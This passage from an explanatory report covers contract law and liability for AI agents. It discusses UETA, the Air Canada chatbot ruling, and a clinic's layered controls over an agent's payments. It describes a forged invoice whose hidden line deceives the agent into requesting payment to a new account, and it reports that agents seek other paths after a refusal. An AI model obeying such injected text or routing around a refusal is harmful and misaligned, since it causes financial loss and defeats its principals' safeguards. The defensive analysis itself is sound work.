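For contracts, American states have a more direct rule. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute adopted by every state except New York, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed their actions. The official comment explains that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. It treats an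 electronic agent as a tool, and the person who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

This was less of a break with tradition than it may seem. Brownsword recalls that English courts had stopped insisting on actual agreement by 1877, when a railway company could rely on its printed terms if it had given customers reasonable notice of them.

Section 14 establishes that a contract can exist, but leaves its terms to other law. Under the Act, someone who mistypes an order on a shop's automated website may be able to cancel it if the site offered no chance to correct the error. This protection covers only human errors, so if a buyer's own agent orders 1,000 boxes of gloves instead of 100, the buyer has to rely on the contract and the general law of mistake. The drafters foresaw programs able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically", and left the courts to adapt the definition.

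### How Air Canada lost over a chatbot

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows that a company can be liable without any proof of what it authorised. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. According to another page on the same website, customers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars, applied for the discount and didn't get it.

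Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the airline was responsible for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

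Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but didn't produce them, so that defence failed. It also offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal inferred that any such evidence wouldn't have helped the airline, and accepted Moffatt's figure. Air Canada lost on both points because it didn't produce evidence that it was best placed to provide.

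The decision carries limited weight because it comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, which Business Law Today notes is not a court. It also concerned misleading information, so it doesn't settle what happens when an agent signs a contract or moves money.

### What signed evidence would change

A signature mainly helps to establish whose act a record was. Under section 9 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and either side can prove this in any manner. A key pair or another security procedure counts as evidence, and a stronger procedure deserves more weight. The other side can still offer evidence of forgery.

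A signed limit, such as the 400-euro limit in Ines's token, can also restrict apparent authority. But under the American Law Institute's rules, if an agent doesn't reveal that it is acting for someone, the principal can't rely on private instructions that gave the agent less authority than an outsider would expect.

But a signed permission can also bind the clinic for longer than it wants. Suppose the manager signs a permission valid until Friday and withdraws it on Wednesday. The agent's actual authority ends once it has notice of the withdrawal. Its apparent authority lasts as long as the supplier can reasonably believe the permission still stands, and the signed Friday expiry date supports that belief. If the supplier could have checked for a withdrawal and didn't, that belief is harder to defend as reasonable.

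Signatures would have made little difference to Moffatt's case. A signed copy of the chatbot's answer would have been more reliable than a screenshot, but an Air Canada employee had already admitted the words were misleading. The two sides disagreed about who was responsible for them. For payments too, the liability rules described under AP2 decide who bears the loss, and a signature supplies only some of the facts.

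### The clinic with 10,000 actions a month

The clinic in the opening example can use all three modes at once. Suppose its agent performs 10,000 actions a month, counting every e-mail it reads and every order it looks up. All figures for the clinic are illustrative.

If the agent breaks its written rules in 0.1 per cent of its 10,000 actions a month, the clinic has 10 breaches a month. Reviewing every action for 30 seconds would take about 83 hours, or half a full-time job. A reviewer working at the pace of Yan's participants would need only 22 hours, but if they were also as lenient as those participants, they would approve four of the 10 breaches.

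The clinic can do better by sorting actions by whether they can be reversed. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades financial agents' actions mainly this way, and classes carrying out a payment as irreversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: there is a full record of it, the person can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A payment fails this test because only the recipient or a bank can send the money back. A regular supplier will usually refund an overpayment and a thief won't, so the risk of the same bank command depends heavily on the account number.

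| Action | Times a month | Can the clinic undo it? | Possible loss | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read e-mails, invoices and orders | 8,900 | Nothing to undo unless the contents leak | Confidential data | Rule; no access to patient files |
| Enter invoices in the accounts | 700 | Yes, from earlier versions | Staff time | Rule |
| Write to suppliers | 240 | No | Usually small | Rule; block unknown addresses |
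| Pay a known supplier up to 500 euros | 120 | Usually, by refund | Up to 500 euros each | One signed permission a month, with a total budget |
| Pay a known supplier more than 500 euros | 25 | Usually, but perhaps slowly | Thousands of euros | One signature for each payment |
| Add a supplier or change an account number | 10 | Not once money has gone there | Every later payment to that account | Signatures from two people |
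| Change limits, create credentials or delete payment records | 5 | Not reliably | No clear upper limit | Block |

This requires 46 signatures a month: one for the small payments, 25 for the large ones and 20 for the supplier list. Even at five minutes each, ten times as long as in the blanket review, they take less than four hours in total. The signers have time to call a supplier, and they see few enough requests that an odd one may stand out.

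If the 10 breaches were spread evenly, about nine would occur while the agent was reading, and a breach would affect a payment or the supplier list about once every six months. But an attacker will aim for the payments, so the clinic shouldn't rely on that average. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that detection afterwards is not enough when a loss is both irreversible and larger than an organisation can accept. In those cases, the agent must either lack permission for the action or pass it to a separate process with its own authorisation. The last two rows of the table follow this advice.

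The hidden line in the forged invoice for 4,800 euros may still deceive the agent, which then asks the bank to pay a new account. The bank refuses because the account isn't on the list and nobody has signed. The manager and the bookkeeper then receive a request to add the account, with a note that the account number came from an e-mail that morning and differs from the one on file. The bookkeeper calls the supplier on the phone number in the clinic's own records and discovers the fraud. If both sign without checking, the clinic probably loses the money, but the record shows who signed and what the request contained.

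The same arrangement stops the false invoice for 450 euros if it names a new account. Paying the genuine bill for the vaccine refrigerator no longer requires a change to the bank's limit, because the manager can sign for that one payment. The bank then sends it, and there is a record of who made the exception.

The bookkeeper matters because the manager may want the refrigerator badly enough to overlook a problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends separating the roles, so that the person who reviews an agent's work doesn't also benefit from approving it.

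Actions covered by a rule also need some limits. Reading data, for example, is harmless unless the agent then sends it to the wrong person. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that asks for approval when an agent that has read data tries to contact a destination that isn't on an approved list. In replays of recorded runs, the guard flagged the relevant action in all 29 attacks they could trace, while a simpler check that only separated reading from writing flagged it in 18. The guard added nine requests for approval across 1,209 harmless runs. The 11 extra detections all depended on counting a visit to a web page as a possible leak, so the result may not carry over to other settings.

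Undoing an action can also cause damage. If the clinic restores Monday's accounts to remove a wrong entry, it also deletes what the bookkeeper entered on Tuesday. Waghmare and Sufi saw this happen in their tests with files and databases. Their ratings of 536 tools are drafts. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI assistance, and only 75 matched. The clinic should therefore test its own recovery steps before it relies on them.

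Some fraud would still get through. A dishonest supplier on the list could add one false bill for under 500 euros each month, and the bank would pay it. The rule "pay only for goods the clinic needs" forbids this, but someone has to check the bills against it. If the bookkeeper checks a random 20 of the 120 small payments each month, each false bill has a one-in-six chance of being picked. Over a year, the chance of picking at least one false bill is 1 − (5/6)¹², or about 89 per cent.

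### What each mode needs from the others

Someone has to set a rule before a barrier can enforce it. The clinic, for example, needs a written rule for adding suppliers to the list, and a person responsible for applying it, before the bank can enforce the list.

The signatures protect money only if the bank refuses unsigned payments and the agent has no other way to pay, so the clinic has to take away the agent's company credit card. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that agents by design try alternative paths after a refusal, so the agent may well look for another way to pay.

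All three modes also need someone outside the arrangement who can demand the records and impose a penalty. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Blycha and colleagues report that the state alleged OpenAI had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and had misled the public about their safety. In such a case, a court can order a company to hand over documents it would not otherwise publish.

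The clinic needs a smaller version of this. The manager can't do the job, because most of the signatures are hers. An outside accountant could compare the bank's log with the signed permissions every quarter. The clinic's board would have to guarantee access to both records, and be willing to lower the manager's limit or replace the agent's supplier if the accountant found a problem.
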